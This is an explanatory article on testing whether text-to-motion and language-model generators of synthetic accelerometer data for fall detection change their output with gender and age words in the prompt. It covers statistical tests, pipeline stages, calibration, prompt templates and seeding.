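# Testing whether sensor-data generators respond differently to gender and age in the prompt

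## What the test asks, and the ideas it needs

A sensor-data generator is a model that produces artificial sensor readings from a written description. Given a prompt such as "an elderly woman slips and falls", it returns a table of numbers resembling the output of a motion sensor worn by someone falling. Developers use these readings to train devices such as smartwatches that detect a fall and call for help. To test whether a generator responds to gender and age, researchers change only the words for gender and age in the prompt (the demographic descriptors) and check statistically whether the readings change too.

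Falls kill 684,000 people a year, according to WHO's *Step Safely*, yet sensor recordings of real falls are scarce. Klenk, Schwickert and colleagues (2016), in *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository*, estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, or 10,000 rounds of measurement with batteries that last ten days. Their project pooled data from six institutions and more than 2,000 participants over four years, and yielded 208 verified falls.

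Developers mostly train fall detectors on staged falls, which young, healthy volunteers perform in a laboratory. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors on staged falls, then tested them on new staged falls and on real falls from the FARSEEING collection, where the average faller was 76. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of falls a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Four of the six scored 0.95 or more on staged falls but between 0.37 and 0.62 on real ones. Most of their alarms were still correct, but each missed more than half of the real falls. Age is one possible reason. Another is that people who fall on purpose move differently from people who slip.

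Developers can generate artificial falls without anyone getting hurt, and they can ask for a thousand falls by elderly women as easily as for one. But that only helps if the word "elderly" changes the data, so somebody has to check whether it does. Alamgeer, Souissi and Ngu (2025), in *AI-Generated Fall Data*, tested six generators and found no significant effect of words for gender or age.

### What the sensor records, and two ways to imitate it

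An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. When the sensor is worn on the lower back, these axes run up and down, front to back, and side to side. At 100 readings a second, a three-second recording has 300 time steps with three numbers each, or 900 numbers in total.

Gravity shows up in the readings, which makes posture visible. In one real fall that Klenk and colleagues describe, the vertical axis shows about 10 m/s² while the person stands. The person then falls backward, the vertical axis drops to 0, and the front-to-back axis goes to 10, because gravity now pulls along that axis. Many analysts merge the three axes into a single magnitude,

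$$M = \sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2 + a_z^2},$$

which depends less on how the sensor sits on the body. The price is that direction disappears: someone standing still and someone lying still both give a magnitude of about 10.

Generators imitate these recordings in two main ways. In one, a text-to-motion model turns the prompt into a moving 3D skeleton, and a second program calculates what a sensor on that skeleton would register. In *Generating Virtual On-body Accelerometer Data from Virtual Textual Descriptions* (Leng, Kwon and Plötz, 2023), ChatGPT writes varied descriptions of an activity, and a motion model called T2M-GPT turns each one into the positions of 22 joints over time. Simulation software then calculates the acceleration at each joint and adds the kind of noise real sensors have. Finally, the method uses a small amount of real data to adjust the artificial readings to the range of the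 real sensor. *IMUdrape* (Leng and Plötz, 2026) uses a newer motion model, HY-Motion 1.0, and dresses the moving body in simulated clothes, because a sensor sewn into a loose shirt swings with the fabric.

A text-to-text model does not use a skeleton. The tester asks a general language model, such as GPT-4o, to write the readings as a table with columns x, y and z, with or without a few real recordings as examples. The readings need not match a movement that a human body could make. Alternatively, the language model can write a program that produces the readings. *CodeTS* (2026) takes this second approach to time series in general, and warns against using the results in place of validated observations where the stakes are high.

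### Distributions, the null hypothesis and the p-value

Most generators are partly random, so the same prompt can give a hard fall on one run and a softer one on the next. A single pair of clips (generated recordings) therefore shows very little, and the tester has to compare whole sets.

In an invented example, a tester runs the prompts "a person slips and falls" and "an elderly person slips and falls" four times each, and records the highest acceleration in each clip in g, the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²). The clips from the neutral condition, whose prompt states no gender or age, peak at 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 g. The "elderly" clips peak at 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 g, so their average peak is a quarter lower.

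The tester wants to know the distribution of peaks under each prompt, which is how often each value would come up if the generator ran forever. Four clips give only a rough estimate of it. The tester can plot that estimate as a cumulative distribution curve, which shows, for every value, the share of clips at or below it.

| Peak (g) | Share of neutral clips at or below | Share of "elderly" clips at or below | Gap |
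|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The "elderly" curve climbs earlier because its peaks are lower. The largest gap between the curves, called D, is 0.75. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses D to measure how much the curves differ.

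Whether 0.75 is a large gap depends on how large a gap chance alone would produce. The null hypothesis is that the word "elderly" does not change the distribution of peaks. If that is true, the labels on the eight clips are arbitrary, and any four of the eight peaks could just as well have been the "elderly" ones. There are 70 ways to pick four peaks out of eight, and 16 of them give a gap of 0.75 or more. The p-value is therefore 16/70, or about 0.23, which means that if the word has no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur nearly a quarter of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

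A change of 0.2 g in one clip would make this result significant. If the "elderly" clip that peaked at 3.0 g had peaked at 2.8 g instead, all four "elderly" peaks would lie below all four neutral ones, and D would be 1. Only 2 of the 70 arrangements give a D that large, so the p-value would fall to about 0.03.

A two-sample test tests the null hypothesis that two sets of data come from the same distribution. Its p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. In the example, the p-value of 0.23 does not mean that "elderly" has no effect. The observed drop was large, but four clips per prompt are too few to distinguish a real drop from chance. With very many clips, even a difference too small to matter in any product can give a tiny p-value.

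### Change, realism and harm

People who run such a test usually care about something larger than the p-value, such as whether the generated data are biased. That worry contains at least three questions:

1. Change: does the output change with the descriptor?
2. Realism: does the change match real differences between people?
3. Harm: does the data disadvantage a group once a developer trains a product on it?

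A two-sample test comparing neutral clips with "elderly" clips can only detect whether the generator's output changes with the prompt. Both sets of clips are generated, and the test uses no recordings of older people and no fall detector. The p-value would therefore be the same whatever older people's falls really look like.

Research on language models shows that changing the group named in a prompt can change the output without making it more realistic. Some researchers use these models to simulate survey respondents, stating in the prompt which group the model should answer for. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) replaced the entire identity in such prompts and compared the predicted answers with those of real respondents to Pew surveys in the United States. The predictions moved by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably toward the new group's real answers. With enough samples,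 a test for change alone could still have given a significant result, and a reader might have concluded that the model could reproduce the differences between the groups.

Showing harm also requires measuring the finished product's error rate for each group. *Synthetic Data-Guided Feature Selection for Robust Activity Recognition in Older Adults* (2026) notes that commercial activity trackers are typically designed around middle-aged adults and work unreliably for older people, whose gait is slower and more variable. Few researchers check for such failures. In *(Un)fair devices*, Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on wearable and mobile sensing in one leading journal. Only about 5% of its papers from 2018 to 2025 met their criteria, which included measuring how performance varied with traits such as age, gender or race. Fewer than four in ten of those papers reported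 participants' age, and the mean among those that did was 34.

Knowing whether a generator's output changes with the prompt is not enough to tell whether the generator causes harm. A generator might not respond to the word "elderly" at all and still do no harm, because the developer also has plenty of real recordings from older people. Another might produce realistic falls by older people and still contribute to a bad product, if the developer adds only ten of them to a training set with thousands of falls by young people.

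### Why either answer can be bad news

No single result of the test is always the good one, because a faulty generator can still produce the result a user hopes for. Someone worried about discrimination will hope for no difference between "man" and "woman", while someone who needs data on older people will hope for a large difference between "young" and "elderly".

A difference between the outputs for two prompts may be a stereotype, as it often is in generated images. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gave image generators pairs of prompts for a man and a woman in the same job. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the gender word could cause a difference between them. The generators drew the gender they were asked for, but they tended to show the man working at the machine or the stove and the woman smiling or posing for the camera.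 A two-sample test on posture would correctly detect that the gender word matters, but it could not show that the difference was a stereotype rather than a fact about engineers or cooks.

Movement data can have the same problem. Some motion datasets carry labels for style, such as "childlike". *Generating Attribute-Aware Human Motions from Textual Prompt* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such labels usually describe performers imitating a way of moving, and that in widely used style datasets a single actor performs all the styles. A generator that learned old age this way could respond strongly to "elderly" but reproduce an actor's idea of it, perhaps a stoop and a shuffle. A developer who took the low p-value as proof of success would then train a fall detector on exaggerated imitations of how old people move.

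If the output does not differ between groups, the danger is instead that one group's way of moving is missing altogether. The same paper observes that text descriptions of motion usually cover the action and leave out the person performing it. In KIT, one of the standard datasets, 90% of the 55 subjects were between 18 and 45. A model trained on such data may have learned little about how "elderly" people move, and will then generate roughly a young adult's fall when the prompt asks for an elderly person's. Filtering for clips that show the right activity does not help much, because motions generated from text can match the activity label and still miss the style in which a person carries it out (*VSMP-IMU*, 2026). *IMUGPT 2.0* (Leng, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this style varies by contrasting a skinny teenager with a muscular athlete doing the same activity. In one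 respect the developer is now worse off than with no artificial data, because hundreds of files marked "elderly" make the training set appear to cover a group that it leaves out.

That generator would count as a success in much of the research on AI fairness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They argue that some differences are real and that a good model should account for them; their examples include the US military draft, which applies only to men. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) calls consistent treatment across groups "formal equality" and presents the recognition of meaningful differences as its complement. Which of the two applies depends on the task. An applicant's gender should not change a loan decision,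 but the age of a person who falls may well change the acceleration at the hip, and a generator that removes this difference is inaccurate.

The same authors also object to benchmarks that compare outputs for two groups without stating whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They regard these benchmarks as too underspecified to measure whether a model handles group differences properly. Comparing neutral and "elderly" clips without such a standard has the same problem. For a fall detector, though, the standard is easy to state: the "elderly" clips should resemble the falls that older people actually have. Checking that requires recordings of older people, and developers turned to generators because those recordings are scarce.

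## How a word such as "elderly" reaches the generated signal

In a text-to-motion pipeline, a prompt such as "an elderly woman slips and falls" passes through a text encoder, a motion model, a sensor simulator and a calibration step before it becomes accelerometer readings. The words "elderly" and "woman" can lose their effect at any of these steps. If the final readings show no difference, the tester cannot tell from them whether the motion model ever produced one, or which step removed it.

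### Captions that describe actions

The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. Developers usually use an existing encoder. The motion model MoMask, for example, uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Such an encoder will give different vectors for "an elderly woman" and "a person". But the motion model must also connect that difference to a way of moving, which it can learn only from the captions in its own training data.

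Many motion models are trained on HumanML3D, a dataset introduced in *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2022) and assembled from existing motion-capture recordings. It has 14,616 clips totaling 28.6 hours, and 44,970 captions. Each clip usually has three captions, averaging 12 words, written by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were instructed to describe the motion. Guo and colleagues also designed their own model's text encoder around motion. It tags motion-related words as directions, body parts, objects or actions, and has no tag for kinds of people.

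Nobody seems to have published a count of the words for age and gender in these captions. The closest is an informal blog post by hlinhn, who made a word cloud from the captions and left out "person" and "man" because both were so frequent. "Man" is therefore common, but it may be a poor guide to the performer. Guo and colleagues fitted every motion to a standard skeleton before the workers described it, so the workers probably saw a figure without the performer's build, and some may have written "man" for any figure. A model that learned from such captions would treat "a man falls" and "a person falls" as the same instruction.

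Leng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mention the person's age or physique in the descriptions of everyday activities used by their pipeline, IMUGPT 2.0. They generated sensor readings from those descriptions and trained activity recognisers on the generated and real readings together. One recogniser reached an F1 score of 0.797 without the extra details, 0.791 with age and 0.793 with physique. They found no significant differences, and suggest this is because HumanML3D's captions lack information on age and physique. This evidence is indirect, because a recogniser that only distinguishes activities may score the same even if the readings did change.

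Newer datasets do not necessarily fix this. For *AnyMo* (2026), a vision-language model wrote the captions from video and was prompted to describe only actions and poses, leaving out clothing and facial attributes.

An unfamiliar word can also change the output without making it more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained MoMask on captions without age or gender, then added both to the prompts at test time. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated motions is from real ones (lower is better), rose from 0.245 to 0.957, and the motions matched their descriptions less often. When the training captions also included age and gender, the FID was 0.203, slightly better than the original 0.245. A tester who compared outputs from the model trained without these details, with and without the added words, might well get a tiny p-value because the unfamiliar words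 had disrupted the model's output.

### Motion models and the people they learned from

Some motion models build a movement from tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of short movement fragments. During training, an encoder compresses real motion into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. In MotionGPT, one of the models that Leng and colleagues compared, the codebook has 512 entries and each token stands for four frames. To generate a motion, the model predicts tokens from the text, and a decoder turns them back into poses. Rounding to the nearest entry can erase small differences. If the codebook has no entry for a slightly shorter, more careful step, the encoder will give that step the same token as an ordinary one.

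Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it in stages, with the text vectors guiding each stage. The ones Leng and colleagues used have no learned stopping point, so every clip was six seconds long. Some movements were cut off before they finished, and others repeated. Even if "elderly" in the prompt produces a fall that takes longer, the clip can't be longer.

Neither design can make up for performers who were never recorded. Wang and colleagues list the performers' ages for four motion collections whose clips appear in HumanML3D. The oldest of the 152 performers was 55, while the people who fell in the FARSEEING recordings were 76 on average. Even if every caption had stated the performer's age, these clips would not show how someone in their seventies moves.

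### One skeleton for everyone

Guo and colleagues retargeted all of HumanML3D's clips to a default skeletal template, transferring each performer's movement onto a body of standard proportions. *MotionDuet* (2025) likewise describes the dataset as having a normalised body shape across all samples.

Using a standard skeleton removes the real differences in acceleration that come from body size, including part of the average difference between men and women. If a tall and a short person turn their joints through the same angles at the same moments, every point on the taller body travels further in the same time. For the same joint movements, a body 10% smaller in every dimension has accelerations 10% smaller, before gravity is added. Differences in timing and joint angles can remain. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IAM* that models built on a standard body often produce "averaged" dynamics,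 which look wrong on bodies of other shapes.

Guo and colleagues also converted all clips to 20 frames a second, whereas the sensor described earlier takes 100 readings a second. Successive frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so an impact lasting 30 milliseconds can fall entirely between two of them. Filling in extra readings afterwards makes the file look like real sensor data but does not recover the impact. If older and younger people's falls differ mainly in how sharply the body hits the floor, a model trained at this frame rate is unlikely to show the difference.

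Next, someone has to choose a joint. The natural choice is the pelvis for a sensor on the lower back and the wrist for a smartwatch. If age changes how people throw out their arms to break a fall, the difference might be obvious at the wrist and nearly absent at the pelvis.

### From positions to acceleration

The skeleton gives positions, and the accelerometer needs accelerations. Let $p(f)$ be the position of the joint along one axis in frame $f$, and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. The average velocity from frame $f-1$ to frame $f$ is $(p(f)-p(f-1))/\Delta t$, and from frame $f$ to frame $f+1$ it is $(p(f+1)-p(f))/\Delta t$. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it took, so

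$$a(f) = \frac{p(f+1) - 2p(f) + p(f-1)}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The numerator is the second difference of position. Suppose that during a fall the pelvis is 0.90 m above the floor in one frame, then 0.86 m and 0.80 m in the next two. The second difference is 0.80 − 2 × 0.86 + 0.90 = −0.02 m. At 20 frames a second, $\Delta t^2$ is 0.0025 s², so the acceleration is −8 m/s², or 8 m/s² downward.

A real accelerometer also registers gravity, so the simulator has to add 9.8 m/s² on the vertical axis. An upright sensor in this fall would then read about 1.8 m/s², which is close to zero because the body is nearly in free fall.

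Small changes to the three invented positions show which differences between people come through this calculation:

| Case | Three heights (m) | Second difference (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fall | 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 | −0.020 | −8.0 |
| Pelvis 5 cm lower throughout | 0.85, 0.81, 0.75 | −0.020 | −8.0 |
| Body 10% smaller | 0.81, 0.774, 0.72 | −0.018 | −7.2 |
| Middle height 1 cm too high | 0.90, 0.87, 0.80 | −0.040 | −16.0 |

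A person who stands with bent knees and a lower pelvis, as an older person might, produces exactly the same acceleration as someone who stands straight, because the second difference cancels any constant offset in position. It also cancels any constant speed, so steady slow and steady fast walking differ only in the bobbing and braking of each step.

A stoop can still show up through gravity if the simulator tilts the virtual sensor with the body. Leaning forward 20 degrees puts about 3.4 m/s² of gravity on the front-to-back axis of a sensor worn on the back. This effect is lost if the pipeline uses only joint positions and not the sensor's orientation, or if an analyst merges the axes into a magnitude.

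Changes of tempo, by contrast, strongly affect the signal. A movement that follows the same path but takes 20% longer has accelerations about 31% lower, because acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the duration. If the motion model makes "elderly" people move more slowly, accelerometer readings are a sensitive way to detect it.

They are just as sensitive to errors. In the last row of the table, one centimetre of jitter in a single frame doubles the acceleration. A motion model's output can look smooth to a viewer and still contain errors of that size, which can hide a modest effect of age in the readings.

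### Noise and calibration

In the *VSMP-IMU* pipeline, the simulator adds a constant bias and random noise to the signal. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the sensor's mounting angle, the bias and the noise level until statistics such as the spread of energy across frequencies match real recordings. Random noise does not systematically change the difference between conditions, but it increases the variation within each, so the tester needs more clips to detect the same difference.

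Calibration can do more damage. *VSMP-IMU* matches artificial readings to real ones by rank, on each axis separately:

$$x_r = G_r^{-1}(F_v(x_v)).$$

Here $x_v$ is an artificial reading, $F_v$ gives its rank among the artificial readings as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $G_r^{-1}$ returns the real reading with the same rank. For example, the lowest artificial value becomes the lowest real value, and the artificial median becomes the real median.

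The effect of calibration on a demographic difference depends on which clips share the curve $F_v$. For example, four "young" readings could have values of 12, 16, 20 and 28 m/s², four "elderly" readings 8, 10, 13 and 18, and the real reference readings 10, 14, 19 and 25. If a developer calibrates each condition separately, both sets become 10, 14, 19 and 25, which removes the difference that the word produced in the motion model's output. A two-sample test on the pooled readings would then find a gap of zero, however large the original one was. Differences in the order of the readings over time would remain, but a test that compares only distributions of values would not detect them.

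If all eight readings share one curve, however, they all go through the same increasing function, which keeps them in order. The KS statistic D depends only on that order, so D stays the same for the readings of a single axis, apart from possible ties. The sizes of the differences still change. If the reference recordings come from young volunteers, the calibration compresses both conditions into the range of young volunteers' movements.

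*VSMP-IMU* measured how much of a requested change survives to the end of the pipeline. It varied the requested pace of 12 activities (slow, moderate or fast) and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Requested pace correlated at 0.92 with the pace of the generated movement, but only at 0.61 with the final calibrated signal. For the size of the movement, the final correlation was 0.75. Those prompts said directly how to move, whereas "elderly" affects the readings only if the motion model first translates it into something like a slower pace, so its effect may well be weaker from the start.

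A tester who can save the output at each stage should compare the conditions on the skeleton, the uncalibrated acceleration and the final readings. A difference that is clear on the skeleton but missing from the final readings suggests that the simulator or the calibration removed it. If the skeletons do not differ either, the problem lies with the motion model or its captions.

### Gender in the movement itself

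Some evidence suggests that the pipeline preserves more information about the person than the steps described so far would imply. Wang and colleagues took real motions by performers of known gender, passed them through the encoder that MoMask uses to make its tokens, and plotted the resulting features with t-SNE, which maps similar items close together. The men's and women's motions formed distinct clusters. All of these motions had already gone through the HumanML3D processing, so the encoder was detecting differences that the standard skeleton had not removed.

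However, the map gives only visual evidence, and the paper doesn't measure how well the clusters separate. Some of the separation could also come from differences between the recordings, since the motions came from nine collections made with different equipment and activities. The result supports the claim that motion data in this format can carry information about gender. Since the features came from real motion, with no prompt involved, it does not show that typing "woman" makes MoMask produce a woman's way of moving.

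Wang and colleagues' model, AttrMoGen, addresses the gap between the word and the movement by taking age and gender out of the text. The user describes the action in words and sets gender (male or female) and age group (5–18, 19–35, 36–59 or 60–88) as separate inputs. For this to work, the tokens must describe only the action, so that age and gender have to come from the separate inputs.

The encoder that makes the tokens learns this through a contest with a second network. The second network tries to guess the performer's age group and gender from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to make those guesses as uncertain as possible. In the notation of information theory, training pushes down

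$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S),$$

where $S$ is the encoder's output, $A$ is the performer's age and gender, and $H$ measures uncertainty. $H(A)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the output, and $H(A \mid S)$ is what remains afterwards. With equally many men and women, gender alone accounts for one bit of uncertainty. An output that gives the gender away removes the whole bit, and an output that reveals nothing removes none of it.

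As a further check on the encoder, the decoder redraws each motion with a randomly chosen age and gender, so a young man's jump might become an old woman's. The encoder then has to give nearly the same description for both versions. The decoder also learns to rebuild the original motion from that description plus the correct age and gender. Once the description no longer contains age and gender, the decoder can get them only from the separate inputs.

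To generate a new motion, AttrMoGen uses a transformer to predict action tokens from the text, and its decoder combines them with the age and gender the user has set. It reached an FID of 0.089, against 0.203 for a version of MoMask trained on captions that included age and gender. On the t-SNE map, the features from AttrMoGen's encoder no longer clustered by gender, but its generated motions did, more clearly than MoMask's.

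A tester would learn almost nothing from writing "elderly" in AttrMoGen's text prompt, because training has removed age from the tokens that the model produces from the text. The tester has to change the age input instead and keep the text the same. Even then, the model can't distinguish a 62-year-old from an 85-year-old, since both belong to the oldest group.

### Models with a body shape or a surface

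Other recent models restore the body shape that the standard skeleton removed. *Shape My Moves* (2025) generates motion for a body with given measurements, using the 449 body shapes behind HumanML3D and 2,000 more. Its training data described men's and women's bodies in separate formats, where the same numbers can represent very different bodies, so its developers converted everything to one gender-neutral format. This conversion removes the label "female" but can preserve a woman's proportions.

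Jia and colleagues let the user describe the person in words, such as "a tall, athletic male", or supply a photograph. Their model generates ten numbers for body shape together with the motion, so that the two can influence each other during training. As in AttrMoGen, the description of the person is separate from the description of the action. For their own video dataset, they had a language model rewrite the action captions to remove any mention of identity. They report an average height error of 5.8 mm on HumanML3D and 53.5 mm on people who did not appear in the training data. The model can therefore generate the right body, but a correct height does not guarantee that the body moves like a person of the stated age, because a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old can have the same height and waist.

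A model of the body's surface improves the placement of the virtual sensor, because a real sensor sits on the skin or clothing, whereas a joint is a point inside the body. According to *VSMP-IMU*, the earlier system Text2IMU attaches virtual sensors to a model of the human surface, and IMUdrape, described in the previous section, simulates the clothes as well. On a surface model, a larger waist moves a belt-worn sensor further from the spine, so the sensor swings through a wider arc when the trunk turns. Words about a person's build can therefore affect the signal through body shape, but words about age can still affect it only through the movement.

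### Language models that write the numbers directly

A text-to-text model skips all of these steps, so the word "elderly" can affect every number directly. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about old age, frailty and falls, so missing captions limit them much less than they limit a motion model.

The drawback is that the numbers need not correspond to the movement of a body. A language model could produce its "elderly" version by writing the same fall with every value a third smaller, because texts describe older people as slow and weak. A two-sample test would easily detect this change, but the result need not match any real fall. The rows can also be physically impossible. If the acceleration magnitude stays near zero for a full second, the sensor must have been in free fall and dropped 4.9 m, much farther than someone falls when they slip in a kitchen. A skeleton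 that stays within human proportions and ends up on the floor rules out most errors of this kind.

Real recordings placed in the prompt as examples can make the output more plausible, but they may also act like the reference data in calibration. If the examples come from young volunteers and the language model stays close to them, the "elderly" falls it generates will resemble young volunteers' falls. If the tester gives different examples for each condition, the readings may differ because of the examples, even if the word "elderly" has no effect.

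## Writing the prompts and generating the samples

Anything that changes along with the descriptor, such as the examples given to each condition, a pronoun, the setting or the length of the clip, can produce a difference that the tester mistakes for an effect of age or gender. The tester therefore writes each action once, leaves a blank for the description of the person, and changes only that description.

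### One action, eighteen prompts

A template for one fall could be "[Person] walks across a room, slips and falls backward onto the floor." Combining age and gender gives nine conditions, and two wordings of each give 18 prompts:

| | No age stated | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gender stated** | a person; an individual | a young person; a 25-year-old person | an elderly person; a 78-year-old person |
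| **Man** | a man; a male person | a young man; a 25-year-old man | an elderly man; a 78-year-old man |
| **Woman** | a woman; a female person | a young woman; a 25-year-old woman | an elderly woman; a 78-year-old woman |

The second wording helps show whether a result depends on one phrase. A language model may associate "elderly" with frailty much more strongly than it does "78-year-old". If the readings change with both wordings, the cause is more likely to be age. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, uses two equivalent versions of each basic prompt for the same reason.

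The two neutral wordings, "a person" and "an individual", mean the same thing, so a difference between their outputs shows how strongly the generator reacts to wording alone. A prompt with an adjective unrelated to falling, such as "a blue-eyed person", is also useful because an unfamiliar word alone can disrupt the output, as it did with MoMask. If "blue-eyed" changes the readings as much as "elderly" does, age is probably not the explanation.

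The combinations are there because a descriptor can affect one group and not another. Suppose the average peak is 3.4 g for "a young man" and 2.6 g for "an elderly man", but 3.1 g for both "a young woman" and "an elderly woman". Averaged over gender, old age lowers the peak by 0.4 g, which is wrong for men and for women. The tester can measure the mismatch by subtracting the women's age effect from the men's:

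$$(2.6 - 3.4) - (3.1 - 3.1) = -0.8 \text{ g}.$$

One template covers only one kind of fall, so the tester needs many templates, with different causes, directions and starting positions. Even a long list can be repetitive. Alamgeer and colleagues published 50 prompts for the experiments that followed their demographic test, and in 15 of the prompts the person falls "on his head". Two others describe someone who runs, slips and falls flat on the floor, and differ almost only in capitalization.

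They chose these prompts over more than 200 attempts, watching the animations and keeping the prompts that gave realistic falls. This is a sensible way to make training data, but it can bias a test. If the tester selects templates by looking only at clips of "a person", some will pass because those clips happened to turn out well. The "elderly" clips were not selected this way and may look worse for that reason alone. It is fairer to judge all versions of a template by the same standard, and then generate new clips for the test.

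### Hidden cues

A prompt can indicate age or gender through words other than the one being varied. To avoid this when testing image generators, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being, then replaced that word with "man" or "woman", or the plural.

Pronouns are easy to overlook when removing demographic cues from prompts. Alamgeer and colleagues say they removed these cues from their 50 later prompts, yet 27 of them contain "he" or "his" and none contains "she" or "her". A typical one is "A person walks, slips suddenly, and falls on his back on the floor". Because "his" makes the person a man, comparing this prompt with a "man" version would reveal little, and changing "a person" to "a woman" would make the prompt contradict itself. Replacing "falls on his back" with "falls backward"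 avoids both problems. The paper does not include the prompts for the demographic test itself, so readers cannot check them for such cues.

Activities are harder to judge. In the same list, six prompts describe "an elderly person" who sits, walks, steps off a curb or falls. The prompts about running, climbing a ladder or riding a scooter all describe "a person". A comparison of the two groups would therefore mix differences in activity, such as running versus walking, with differences in age.

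Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) made 12,000 artificial videos for *OmniFall*, a dataset for video-based fall detection, by filling a template with slots for the person's age, gender and build, the cause and direction of the fall, the setting, the clothing and what the person was doing beforehand. They deliberately matched some of these details to age. Each age group had its own list of 100 indoor and 100 outdoor settings, with playgrounds for children and assisted living facilities for the elderly, and clothing and earlier activities also depended on age. This makes the videos more varied and plausible as training data, but if the "elderly" falls in such a set turn out slower, the cause could be the word "elderly", the assisted living facility or the activity before the fall.

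The tester can fill every prompt slot except gender and age from a single list and use each draw for all groups. If one draw gives a wet kitchen floor and a backward fall, the prompts for the young man, the elderly woman and the neutral person all describe slipping backward in that kitchen.

A cue that appears in every condition can hide a real effect. If every prompt describes a fall in an assisted living facility, the comparison is fair, but "a person" already suggests someone old, so adding "elderly" may change little. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the generator ignores age. Settings that suit any adult, such as a kitchen or a pavement, avoid this problem.

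### Neutral against a group, or group against group

Alamgeer and colleagues compared each group with the neutral condition. This can miss a difference between two groups that lie on opposite sides of neutral. If the average peak is 3.0 g for "a person", 3.2 g for "a man" and 2.8 g for "a woman", each group is 0.2 g from neutral, but the two groups are 0.4 g apart. A test that reliably detects only differences of 0.3 g or more will probably miss both differences from neutral, but it would detect the difference between men and women.

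The same thing happens when a neutral prompt produces a mixture. Suppose half the clips of "a person" move like the "man" clips and half like the "woman" clips. The neutral cumulative distribution curve $F_N$ is then the average of the other two, $F_M$ and $F_W$, so

$$F_N - F_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_W - F_M).$$

The KS statistic D for neutral against "man" is therefore exactly half that for "woman" against "man". The number of clips needed grows roughly with $1/D^2$, so the comparison with neutral needs about four times as many.

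A model may also generate a man by default when the prompt says "a person". Wu and colleagues generated images for neutral, "man" and "woman" versions of the same captions, and the neutral images were consistently more similar to the "man" images than to the "woman" images. In one version of Stable Diffusion, an image-recognition network scored the average similarity at 0.576 for neutral and "man", and 0.543 for neutral and "woman". These were image generators from 2022, so the result does not carry over directly to motion models, but "man" is also very common in the captions of HumanML3D, which makes a similar default plausible there. A tester might then find a significant difference for "woman" and none for "man", and wrongly conclude that the generator responds only to women, when it would be generating a man's fall for both the neutral and the "man" prompts.

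The main test of whether gender changes the output should compare "woman" with "man", and the main test for age should compare "elderly" with "young". *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares groups directly, with prompts such as "A man riding a bike" and "A woman riding a bike". Neutral clips are still useful for finding out what kind of person the model generates by default. They are also the right baseline for a developer who already generates falls of "a person" and wants to know whether adding "elderly" would change the output. The tester should choose the main comparison before seeing any results, because nine conditions give 36 possible pairs, and some are likely to look significant by chance.

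### Fresh seeds or shared seeds

A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random values a generator uses. A generator normally produces the same clip when the prompt, seed, model and software are the same. For each template, the tester can use a new seed for every clip or use the same seeds in every condition.

With fresh seeds, chance affects each clip separately. With shared seeds, the "young" and "elderly" clips form matched pairs. In a diffusion model, both clips in a pair start from the same noise, so if that noise tends to produce a hard fall, it does so in both, and the difference between the two clips cancels much of it. If the peaks in each condition have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two peaks in a pair have correlation $\rho$, then

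$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ g and 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.071 g if the clips in each pair are unrelated. If $\rho$ is 0.8, it falls to 0.032 g, a precision that would take 500 pairs with unrelated clips. Wu and colleagues used the same seeds for the neutral, "man" and "woman" prompts in each set.

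Pairing may help less with models that build a movement from tokens. *T2M-GPT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that picks one token at a time, based on the tokens before it. Once "elderly" changes an early token, the two clips can become increasingly different even though their random values are the same. A small pilot run will show whether $\rho$ is large enough to make pairing worthwhile. Pairing also requires an analysis that uses the pairs, which a later section explains.

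Research code often sets a fixed seed when it starts, so running the program ten times may produce ten copies of one clip. Comparing the files will reveal this. A tester who wants matched pairs should also give each template its own seeds, because otherwise one unusual seed can affect every template.

Chatbots usually offer no control over the seed, so each clip should come from a new conversation. In a later experiment, Alamgeer and colleagues had language models invent 50 falls and then requested the accelerometer data for all 50 in a single file. Clips written in one reply are not independent, because a model can reuse the first clip's pattern in all the others. If a conversation contains both "young" and "elderly" prompts, the model may also exaggerate the contrast between them.

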